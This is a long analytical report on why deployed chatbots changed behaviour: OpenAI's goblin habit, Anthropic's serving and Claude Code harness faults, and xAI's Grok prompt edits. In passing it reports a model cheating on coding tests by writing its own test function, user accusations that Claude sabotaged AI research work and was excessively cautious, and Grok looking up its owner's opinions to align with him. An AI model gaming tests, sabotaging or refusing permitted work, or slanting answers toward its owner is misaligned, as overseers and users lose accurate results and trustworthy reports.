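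They also found a way to confine a habit while training it. They add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original model} \,\|\, \text{model in training})$$

The last term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's when neither has a system prompt. With this penalty, Llama still mentioned goblins in 64.0 per cent of answers under the training prompt, but the share of answers mentioning them under other prompts fell from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent. Engineers can use the penalty without knowing which habit training will produce, as long as they know which setting they want to protect.

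In a separate reinforcement-learning test, the model could cheat on programming problems by supplying its own test function. A version of the penalty cut the cheating rate from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent, including under the prompt used in training. If the penalty worked the same way on style, it might remove the goblins from a company's Nerdy personality as well as elsewhere.

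### Three remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This changed the product but not the model's weights, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped as a result. Based on the shares above, if the 2,500 Nerdy responses had contained goblins at the same rate as the other responses, the total would have fallen from 150 to about 51. Retiring Nerdy could not remove those 51, and users who liked the personality lost it.

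OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes address the cause, but they work only through later training, so they could not help a model already in service, and GPT-5.5's training had started before they were made. A word filter can also remove a sound answer about pond life because it mentions frogs, and it misses any word that nobody thought to list.

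Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI used an instruction to address them there. Willison (2026) quotes it from the Codex base instructions: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The instruction exempts creatures clearly relevant to the user's question. The list baffled people before OpenAI explained itself. Gizmodo considered whether the words were meant to help detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input, but thought this unlikely. The list closely matches the tics OpenAI reported finding in the fine-tuning data.

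Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, correctly assumed from the instruction alone that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot, because companies usually keep system prompts as short as possible. His post appears in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

OpenAI then published a command for anyone who wanted the creatures back. It reads the instructions for GPT-5.5 from a file on the user's computer, removes every line that contains "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. This can bring the creatures back only if the disposition to mention them is still in the weights.

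An instruction may not hide a habit completely. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0 to 100 per cent. A system prompt telling it to refuse lowered the rate only to 26.2 per cent. OpenAI hasn't published a similar figure for goblins that get past the Codex instruction. The instruction also applies only where OpenAI puts it. Gizmodo reports that Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted chat logs from agents running GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a separate agent program. At least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a day.

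The instruction was still a sensible choice, because it took one line of text and a rollback would also have removed GPT-5.5's improvements. But it fixes only one product, and any other developer who builds on the same weights has to notice the goblins and write a similar line.

### Whether later models still do it

After the Codex instruction became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI does not appear to have published a count of goblin mentions for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. GPT-5.6 models, which have newer weights, replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

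OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, gives the best available hint of whether the training changes worked. It warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and suggests a prompt that bans some of them, including "delve", "leverage" and "Bottom Line:", but no creatures. If GPT-6 Astra filled its answers with goblins, the guide would probably mention them, so the changes may well have worked. However, the guide could easily leave out goblins if they appeared only rarely. A better test would be to send the same few thousand ordinary messages to GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with no instruction about creatures, and count how often each model mentions goblins.

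## Claude in 2025 and 2026: worse answers from changes in software

The flattery and the goblins in OpenAI's models both began in training, but Anthropic has twice traced a long run of complaints about Claude to software. In August and September 2025, the faults were in the serving code, which runs the model and picks each token. In March and April 2026, they were in the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After each episode, Anthropic published a postmortem, an engineering report on what went wrong.

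To the people affected, Claude seemed to have become worse. Some concluded that Anthropic was secretly weakening the model to save computing power, which the company denied both times.

### Three faults at once

Users began complaining of worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By the end of the month they were frequent enough that the company opened an investigation, which found three separate faults with overlapping effects.

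| Fault | Began | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | New routing from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback, complete on 2 September |
| Software dropped the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

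The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, a context window (the longest input a model can take) of one million tokens. These requests got worse answers. At first the fault affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which shares out requests among servers, and accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

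About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of misrouted requests can affect a large share of users because an agent sends many requests for a single task. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one going to the wrong place (1 − 0.992^45).

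In practice, the chances of reaching a wrong server weren't independent from one message to the next, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky" and follow-up messages tend to go to the server that handled the first. One user could have a whole conversation on the wrong server while a colleague had no trouble. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were hardly affected. The share of requests sent to the wrong server peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

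Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly, or say whether they ran the same weights as the other servers. If the weights differed, the fault gave some users a different model even though nobody had released one.

The stray characters came from a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. This could put a Thai greeting in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program.

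Anthropic first reported trouble with Opus 4.1 in a short status notice, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Anthropic attributed the problem to a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs its models, and said it lasted from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August, or 56.5 hours. Willison thought the notice remarkable because complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic could serve worse answers during this period while still keeping its promise not to change the model's weights.

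### How the likeliest word could disappear

The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that their software for TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. The software should always pick that token at this setting, so the engineers added a workaround.

The cause was rounding. Anthropic's models compute the probabilities in a 16-bit number format called bf16, which saves memory but keeps only two or three significant digits. The part of a TPU that processes lists of numbers works natively in 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, can therefore make a program faster by converting some steps to 32 bits, and its default settings allow this. Two steps that should find the same highest probability may then use slightly different numbers.

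Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the 16-bit format can hold only multiples of 1/512, or about 0.00195. Suppose the likeliest token has a probability of 0.4010. The nearest multiple is 205/512, so the 16-bit copy is 0.4004. One step now finds the maximum in 32 bits and gets 0.4010. The next step keeps a token only if its 16-bit probability is at least as high as the maximum:

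$$0.4004 \geq 0.4010 \quad \text{(false)}$$

The best token fails a comparison with its own probability, and the software removes it from the candidates. (Anthropic's real code is more complicated. This is just about the simplest test that fails in the right way.)

If the probability were 0.4020, the nearest multiple would be 206/512, or 0.4023, and the token would pass. A tiny change in the input can therefore make the fault appear or disappear. Rounding can also create ties. A rival token with a probability of 0.4000 rounds to 0.4004 in 16 bits, the same value as the leader's 16-bit copy, so the two tie in a 16-bit step but not in a 32-bit one.

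By 11 August 2025 the engineers had a small program that reproduced the December fault, and they had established that the compiler was behaving as designed. They rewrote the sampling code so that the precision no longer clashed. When they deployed the new version on 26 August, they took out the old workaround, since they believed they had fixed the root cause. (Elsewhere in the same postmortem, Anthropic dates the deployment to 25 August.)

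The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. Before the software draws a token, it has to find the most probable ones, which is slow when the model spans tens of chips and each holds part of the list. Anthropic used a faster operation called approximate top-k, which looks for the *k* most probable tokens and accepts some errors among the least likely of them. This is normally harmless, since no reader will notice if the operation should return 50 tokens and misses the forty-eighth, which had one chance in ten thousand. But for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together), the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

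In the two-weight model, A has a probability of 0.73 at *h* = 1. If a fault in the selection step drops A, the user always receives B, even though the weights are still 2 and 1 and the calculated probabilities are still correct. This fault would distort the answers far more than the one step of retraining towards B, which lowered A's probability to 0.57.

Engineers had trouble isolating the fault. It changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. They confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

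Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which turned out to reduce speed much less than it once had, and moved some other operations to 32 bits. The fix itself changed the output slightly, since some tokens close to the top-p threshold might now fall on the other side of it. The company advised that in rare cases customers might want to adjust their top-p setting.

Even a careful reviewer could have approved every line of the August rewrite, because it did fix the precision problem. The risk came from a compiler operation that the rewrite did not change and an old patch that had a second effect nobody knew about.

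### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is an agent that reads, writes and runs code on a programmer's own computer. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, three changes to Claude Code caused that spring's complaints. The changes also affected Cowork, the company's general-purpose agent, and a software kit that developers use to build their own agents.

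The first change, on 4 March, was to a setting called reasoning effort, which influences how much reasoning Claude writes out before it answers. This reasoning becomes part of the input for everything Claude writes after it. More reasoning usually gives a better answer, but takes longer and uses up more of a subscriber's allowance.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. For some users, the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic lowered the default to medium after finding in its own tests that medium gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks.

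Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to show them that they could raise the setting again, but most people kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, though perhaps not for everyone that day. The changelog that VentureBeat describes lists business customers and people who pay through the API or a cloud provider, but not individual subscribers. By 23 April the default was high for all users, and higher still with the new Opus 4.7.

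The second change, on 26 March, was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. The servers cache the conversation, keeping the processed text for a while so that each call only requires them to process what is new. If the user is away long enough, the servers delete the cached copy to make room and must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives.

This can be expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* includes an extreme case described by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in which a user returns to a session of 900,000 tokens after an hour and uses up a significant part of their usage limit with one message. So Anthropic decided that when a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software would cut Claude's older reasoning from the conversation once, then carry on as normal.

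A bug made the software continue discarding reasoning after one long pause. For every further request in the session, it kept only the most recent block. Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and asks Claude to tidy up a payroll program. Claude works out that one badly named function has to keep its name because another program calls it. It then corrects a date format and adds a test. The input for the fourth step should include the reasoning from all three earlier steps. With the bug, it includes only the reasoning about the test, so Claude may well rename the function.

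The record of Claude's edits was still there, but most of its reasons for them were gone. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software treated the message as a new turn and dropped even the reasoning behind the current job. Users reported that Claude repeated itself, forgot things and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes that the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, since each deletion caused another cache miss. It released a fix on 10 April.

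The third change was an instruction added to Claude Code's system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. The company tried to reduce the length through training, changes to how the product displays reasoning, and prompts, including this instruction. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic saw no loss of quality in several weeks of internal tests and shipped the instruction on 16 April, the day it launched Opus 4.7.

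While looking into the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, a method known as ablation. They also ran a wider range of evaluations than before. On one of these, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3 per cent lower with the length instruction, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The 3 per cent drop comes from a single evaluation, so Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* is too broad in treating it as a drop in the models' performance generally. Anthropic says that the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. The figure doesn't show how much worse an ordinary user's code became.

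Anthropic doesn't explain why shorter remarks led to worse code. A likely reason is that whatever the model writes becomes input for its next step. For example, if it writes between two tool calls that the payroll dates are in London time, it is more likely to write a correct test afterwards. A 25-word limit removes some useful notes along with unnecessary text.

One Reddit user claimed that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit. The user had written a script to counteract them, and InfoQ takes the better results as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This is weak evidence because the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are different from the length limit, and the script was meant to fix five problems at once.

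### Did Claude change, or only what came out?

Anthropic says that its API and its inference layer, the software that runs the models, were unaffected in 2026. The postmortem doesn't say that the weights stayed the same throughout, though InfoQ's article says so in its own words. Anthropic came closest to saying it in a post on X, quoted by Mint, which said that "the models themselves didn't regress". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, also blames the harness.

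There is no sign that new weights played any part in the first two changes. But anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on 16 April received new weights and the new length instruction on the same day, and could not have known which one caused a change in the results. Opus 4.6, which was already in use, did worse on the same evaluation with the instruction than without it, so the instruction alone could make results worse.

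Anthropic's postmortem lists three causes, but the list may be incomplete. It doesn't include adaptive thinking, which Anthropic had introduced in early February and which lets Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason at each turn. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, looked at five transcripts from a dissatisfied user whose requests all had effort set to high. Claude had written no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as the version number of a payment service, and had been correct on the turns with deep reasoning. He suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning and said his team was investigating with the model team. If the missing reasoning caused the errors, the problem was partly in the weights, because the trained model decides when to reason.

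In the token-selection fault of 2025, the software output a different word from the one Claude's weights made most likely. The fault did not change Claude's dispositions, and the same weights produced normal answers again once engineers restored the old code.

The Claude Code changes are harder to classify. With less reasoning available, Claude was more likely to lose track of its task or settle for a poor answer. Someone who used it all day in March could correctly have called this a stable tendency of the deployed model as a whole. But the weights determine how Claude behaves with either a lot of reasoning or a little, and Anthropic's change to the setting determined which behaviour customers saw. An engineer can check this by running the same weights with the old software. If the fault goes away, retraining would be the wrong way to fix it.

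The length instruction resembles the one OpenAI used to suppress goblins. Suppressing the goblins did little harm because they served no purpose, but Opus 4.7 solved problems partly by being long-winded.

Fixing the software also doesn't undo what the faulty version has already produced. A bad edit stays in a customer's program until someone finds it. And if a company trains a later model on transcripts from the faulty period, the effects of the fault can end up in the weights, much as goblins in old answers did when those answers were reused. Nothing suggests that this happened with Claude.

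### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic concedes that the benchmarks it relied on in 2025 did not pick up the problems users were reporting. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. A stray Thai word in the middle of a solution may not affect the final answer, which is usually the only part a benchmark scores.

Chance is another problem. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 questions, that Claude normally gets 80 per cent of them right, and that it gets only 60 per cent right on the wrong server. If 0.8 per cent of requests go astray, the expected score falls by 0.16 points. But luck alone moves the score by about 1.8 points from one run to the next:

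$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

Even in the worst hour, with 16 per cent of requests misrouted, the drop would be 3.2 points, which is less than two such swings. These figures are invented, but they show why a company can run a sensible test and find nothing while thousands of people have good reason to complain. If the benchmark doesn't pass through the routing that customers use, it can't detect this fault at all.

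Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation. They restrict when engineers may look at conversations, especially ones users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about. Users' reports also contradicted each other, because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like routine maintenance.

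Anthropic's tests found that the medium effort setting made Claude slightly less capable, and the company judged the loss worth accepting. InfoQ's claim that the tests failed to catch any of the three changes in 2026 is therefore not quite right about this one. Anthropic misjudged what customers wanted, which a better benchmark wouldn't have revealed.

The reasoning bug went undetected through several reviews by people and automated tools, then through unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It only appeared in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a condition few tests include. Two unrelated changes also made the bug harder to find. One was an internal experiment with how messages queue. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, and it happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the public version.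 The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case" (a rare combination of conditions), are common for some users. Willison had 11 old sessions open when he read the postmortem, after closing dozens more a day or so earlier, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Programmers often leave tasks unfinished overnight, whereas a tester tends to start a new session and complete the task in it.

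The first set of evaluations was too narrow to catch the problem with the length instruction. A broader set would also have needed many tasks to detect a small drop in performance. If each version of the prompt runs on 500 tasks, with a success rate of about 80 per cent, the difference between the two scores typically varies by about 2.5 points by chance, so a true drop of 3 points is hard to detect. With 5,000 tasks, the variation falls to about 0.8 points and the drop is clear. Such tests are costly, which is presumably why few companies run them for a one-line change.

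### Was it deliberate?

Many users thought so, and in 2026 they had some reason to, because Anthropic was short of computing power. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion in April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that it had suffered a series of outages. On 26 March, the day it shipped the faulty reasoning change, Anthropic also made subscribers use up their session limits faster at busy times. An employee said that this was to manage growing demand and that about 7 per cent of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before.

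Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analysed logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions and concluded that since February the model had been reasoning less and editing files before reading enough of them. Cherny disputed her main conclusion, saying that one change she relied on had only hidden the reasoning. He agreed that adaptive thinking and the lower effort setting had probably affected what users saw.

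Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models.

Anthropic's denial for 2025 is easy to believe. Putting Thai greetings into English answers saves no money, and the repair for the token-selection fault made the software slightly less efficient. Whether to believe the 2026 denial depends on what "degrade" means. Anthropic lowered the default effort to save time and tokens, knowing from its own tests that the answers would be slightly worse. Users who suspected the company of trading quality for savings were right about that change.

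Anthropic announced the new default in the changelog and in a message inside Claude Code, so the change was not secret. Anyone using Claude Code could switch back to the old setting, although Nolan found that people on the Pro plan could not do so in Cowork or the desktop app.

The motive is harder to settle. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had trimmed idle sessions to cut its costs and that "latency" was a convenient excuse. Processing fewer tokens shortens waits, makes allowances last longer and lightens the load on the servers, so the change would have looked the same whichever of these Anthropic cared about most. Only its internal discussions could show which it was. The two unintended bugs, in caching and token selection, came from attempts to make the service more efficient or more accurate, and such attempts are a far more common cause of worse software than sabotage.

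Anthropic's response made the suspicion worse. On 11 April one of its engineers said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about declining quality. The company had fixed the reasoning bug the day before but didn't explain it in detail for another twelve days. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes users who felt "gaslit", and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need to hear about a problem while it is happening, since a thorough report weeks later can't help them decide whether to doubt the tool or their own work. The criticism is fair, because even without having found any bugs, Anthropic could have truthfully said in March that some users were reporting worse results and that it didn't know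 why.

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that OpenAI's customers complained in 2023 that GPT-4 was getting "dumber", and that OpenAI denied having made significant changes. In November 2026 several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work on AI. Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied that the company had not trained it to do so and attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution. He also said that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research when it serves them, apart from an error in the first two days of a model called Fable 5. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* also reports that Drew Breunig, a company founder, warned against asking the model to explain itself, because after a session that went badly it will nearly always apologise, even if it made the right decision.

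### What Anthropic changed

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working version of its serving code from a broken one. It said it would continuously run quality checks on the systems customers use, which might have caught the routing fault. It also added a test for unexpected characters and began work on tools that would let engineers investigate complaints without reading more of users' private conversations.

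These repairs made sense for serving faults, but they could do little about the faults of 2026. The API was working properly then, so an evaluation that called it directly would have given normal results while people using Claude Code got worse answers for a month. To find a fault in the harness, a company has to test the exact version its customers have.

Anthropic therefore promised that more of its staff would use the public build of Claude Code. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and still tests the effect of individual lines. Its developers have guidance to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model. Under that guidance, Opus 4.6 would not have received an instruction written for Opus 4.7. Any change that might make Claude less capable is to go through a trial period and a gradual rollout. The company also reset all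 subscribers' usage limits on 23 April and opened an account on X to explain its product decisions.

With these rules, Anthropic treats an English sentence in a prompt more like a new model than like a line of code. This gives up some of the speed that makes prompts attractive. The 25-word limit was in use for four days. Under the new rules, Anthropic might have spent longer than that testing it, but customers would not have received the worse answers it caused.

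The company is also relying more on AI to review its code. It later tested its review tool on the code changes that had introduced the reasoning bug. The tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, but not with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, though the engineers already knew that those changes contained a fault. Anthropic doesn't report how often the tool flags sound code, and reviewers who get too many false alarms start to ignore them.

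By October 2026 Claude was writing roughly 90 per cent of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic said that nobody on the team has a complete mental picture of the program, and described one change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The reasoning bug arose where Claude Code's handling of conversations, the API and the model's extended reasoning met. Human reviewers missed it in the spring, when they may have understood more of the program than they do now.

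## Grok in 2025: who inside a company can change what a model says

The engineers whose changes made Claude worse were authorized to make them. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice said that someone had changed its chatbot, Grok, without permission. In a third incident, Grok praised Hitler after a software update. Besides working as an ordinary chatbot, Grok answers people who mention its @grok account on the social network X, so a bad instruction there affects public replies almost at once.

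The table gives xAI's own account of the three incidents.

| | February | 14 May | 7–8 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | One line of the system prompt | The @grok bot's system prompt | Code that fed outdated instructions to the @grok bot |
| Who did it | An employee who hadn't asked anyone | Someone who got round the review process | Not stated |
| Who noticed | Users who read the prompt | Users, then reporters | Staff, on the morning of 8 July |
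| How xAI reversed it | Deleted the line | Restored the earlier prompt | Switched the bot off and removed the old code |

Outsiders could see what Grok wrote each time, but they could see the instruction responsible only in the February case. No outsider appears to have confirmed who made any of the changes.

### Two edits to the prompt

A week after xAI released Grok 3, several users found a new line in its system prompt, which xAI had left open for users to read: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and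 that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

Babuschkin was partly right to think the episode showed the system working as it should. People discovered the change quickly because the prompts were open, but by his own account one employee had been able to censor answers about the company's owner without anyone else's approval.

Deleting the line may not have brought back the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output probabilities. When someone called for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Grok's searches of X and the web could also explain the change,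 because they alter its input from day to day even when the prompt and the weights stay the same. A tester could separate these explanations by asking the same questions many times with search turned off.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, when someone changed the @grok bot's prompt and the bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists replies to questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the replies, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed the pattern. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

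xAI explained itself late on the Thursday. Its statement, which VentureBeat prints in full, called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a code review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one had circumvented it. xAI didn't name the person, publish the altered text or explain how the edit got past review.

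Without the missing text, it is hard to know why a political instruction affected answers about baseball. Part of the reason must be that the harness puts the system prompt before every question. If somebody writes "always mention X" but means "mention X when it is relevant", the model may also follow the instruction literally. A prompt edit can therefore affect as many subjects as a training step can, but only until someone deletes it.

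Before xAI's statement, outside researchers had guessed that the cause was the system prompt. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that it isn't easy to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly, but that a prompt edit could force it. The replies appeared and vanished quickly, which fits his explanation.

Grok's own account is very weak evidence. Its response to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea of white genocide, but its responses to several users referred to instructions to treat the genocide as real. It also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the wording of the new prompt. A model can copy out its system prompt or make one up, and a reader can't tell which has happened.

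The Decoder nevertheless uses that wording to explain why, on 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. If the prompt did call for scepticism towards "mainstream narratives", as the text given to Tufekci suggests, Grok may have applied that instruction to a subject the editor never had in mind. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on text from the chatbot itself. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

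### Old instructions in new code

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated what it called "an upstream code path" for @grok, meaning software that handles a request before the model receives it. The update restored outdated instructions. The next day the bot praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation from users. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July, when xAI disabled the bot.

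xAI's apology, quoted by iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), calls the cause "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the technical part. Like Anthropic's engineers a year later, xAI's staff ran ablations on the instructions, and they blamed three passages. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, Grok then put matching the thread ahead of its "core values", so it reinforced whatever hate speech the thread already contained.

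This is both a code change and a prompt change, because an engineer altered software, which changed the text the model received.

xAI may well be right that the weights stayed the same, but "independent" claims too much. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, and a model with a stronger disposition to refuse might have responded to them with nothing worse than a rude joke. On 9 July Musk himself said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a remark about the model. Someone could measure how much the weights mattered by giving the same threads and instructions to several different models. xAI has the full input needed for this test. Outsiders don't, and Engadget's quotations from the statement include no figures from the ablations either.

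A second change made the cause harder to identify. In the same few days, xAI had given Grok new published instructions to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, dates this edit to Monday 7 July, citing Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI. Another report dates it a day earlier. Outside observers would have blamed the "politically incorrect" line, and xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts. However, the line isn't among the three passages that the company later blamed. xAI allowed politically incorrect answers again on 15 July, so its staff evidently decided that the line was safe.

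### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week, and users soon found a fault that no instruction explained. Asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, in one word, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches about abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango. The outside evidence is better here than for the other incidents, because the searches appeared in Grok's visible reasoning and several people reproduced them.

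Grok 4's system prompt didn't mention Musk's opinions. For controversial questions, it included an instruction to find sources representing all parties. Willison suggested that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and used his views as a guide to its own answers. The wording of the question also affected the answer. When a user asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok drew on a range of sources and set out arguments for each side.

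xAI later gave much the same explanation. Willison (2025) quotes its statement of 15 July, according to which Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for what xAI or Musk might have said, "to align itself with the company". Nobody had to request this, which points to a disposition in the weights.

xAI used a prompt as the quick repair and promised a slower one. By 13 July it had added a note to the system prompt that this behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later it added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". Like OpenAI's line about goblins, this could suppress the habit but not remove it from the weights.

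The July posts still affected Grok's answers after xAI had removed the faulty instructions from its servers, because jokes about the posts had spread across the internet and Grok's search tool added those jokes to its input. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral meme about MechaHitler and gave that as its name. xAI then edited the prompt again to tell Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

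xAI does not appear to have announced that the promised fix to the model was complete. On 17 November 2025 it released Grok 4.1, and within days users were posting replies in which Grok called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated it. VentureBeat (2025) points out that this didn't settle whether training had made the model favour him. When users put Bill Gates's name into the same questions, Grok was often far more critical, which is hard to blame on the wording alone. On the other hand, people share the funniest screenshots, and nobody counted the dull ones. Praising Musk is also a different habit from looking up his opinions, so the replies don't show that the July fix failed.

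### Changes that nobody had to sneak past review

The New York Times tested how Grok's system prompts affected its answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper's reporters used xAI's API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They asked the questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times and compared the answers.

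One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. Under the early July prompt, it said that data suggested more violent incidents on the left. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, but its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

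A version of Grok sold to businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's and Gemini's. So the prompts seem to have produced most of the slant, but the answers on social questions suggest that the weights limited what a prompt could do. This conclusion assumes that the reporters used the same weights throughout and that the old prompts they supplied were complete. The July incident casts doubt on the second assumption.

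The Times found that some changes followed complaints from Musk. In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. xAI introduced the new prompt a few weeks later. Fortune's reporter wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was behind xAI's changes, and the timing alone doesn't prove that he was.

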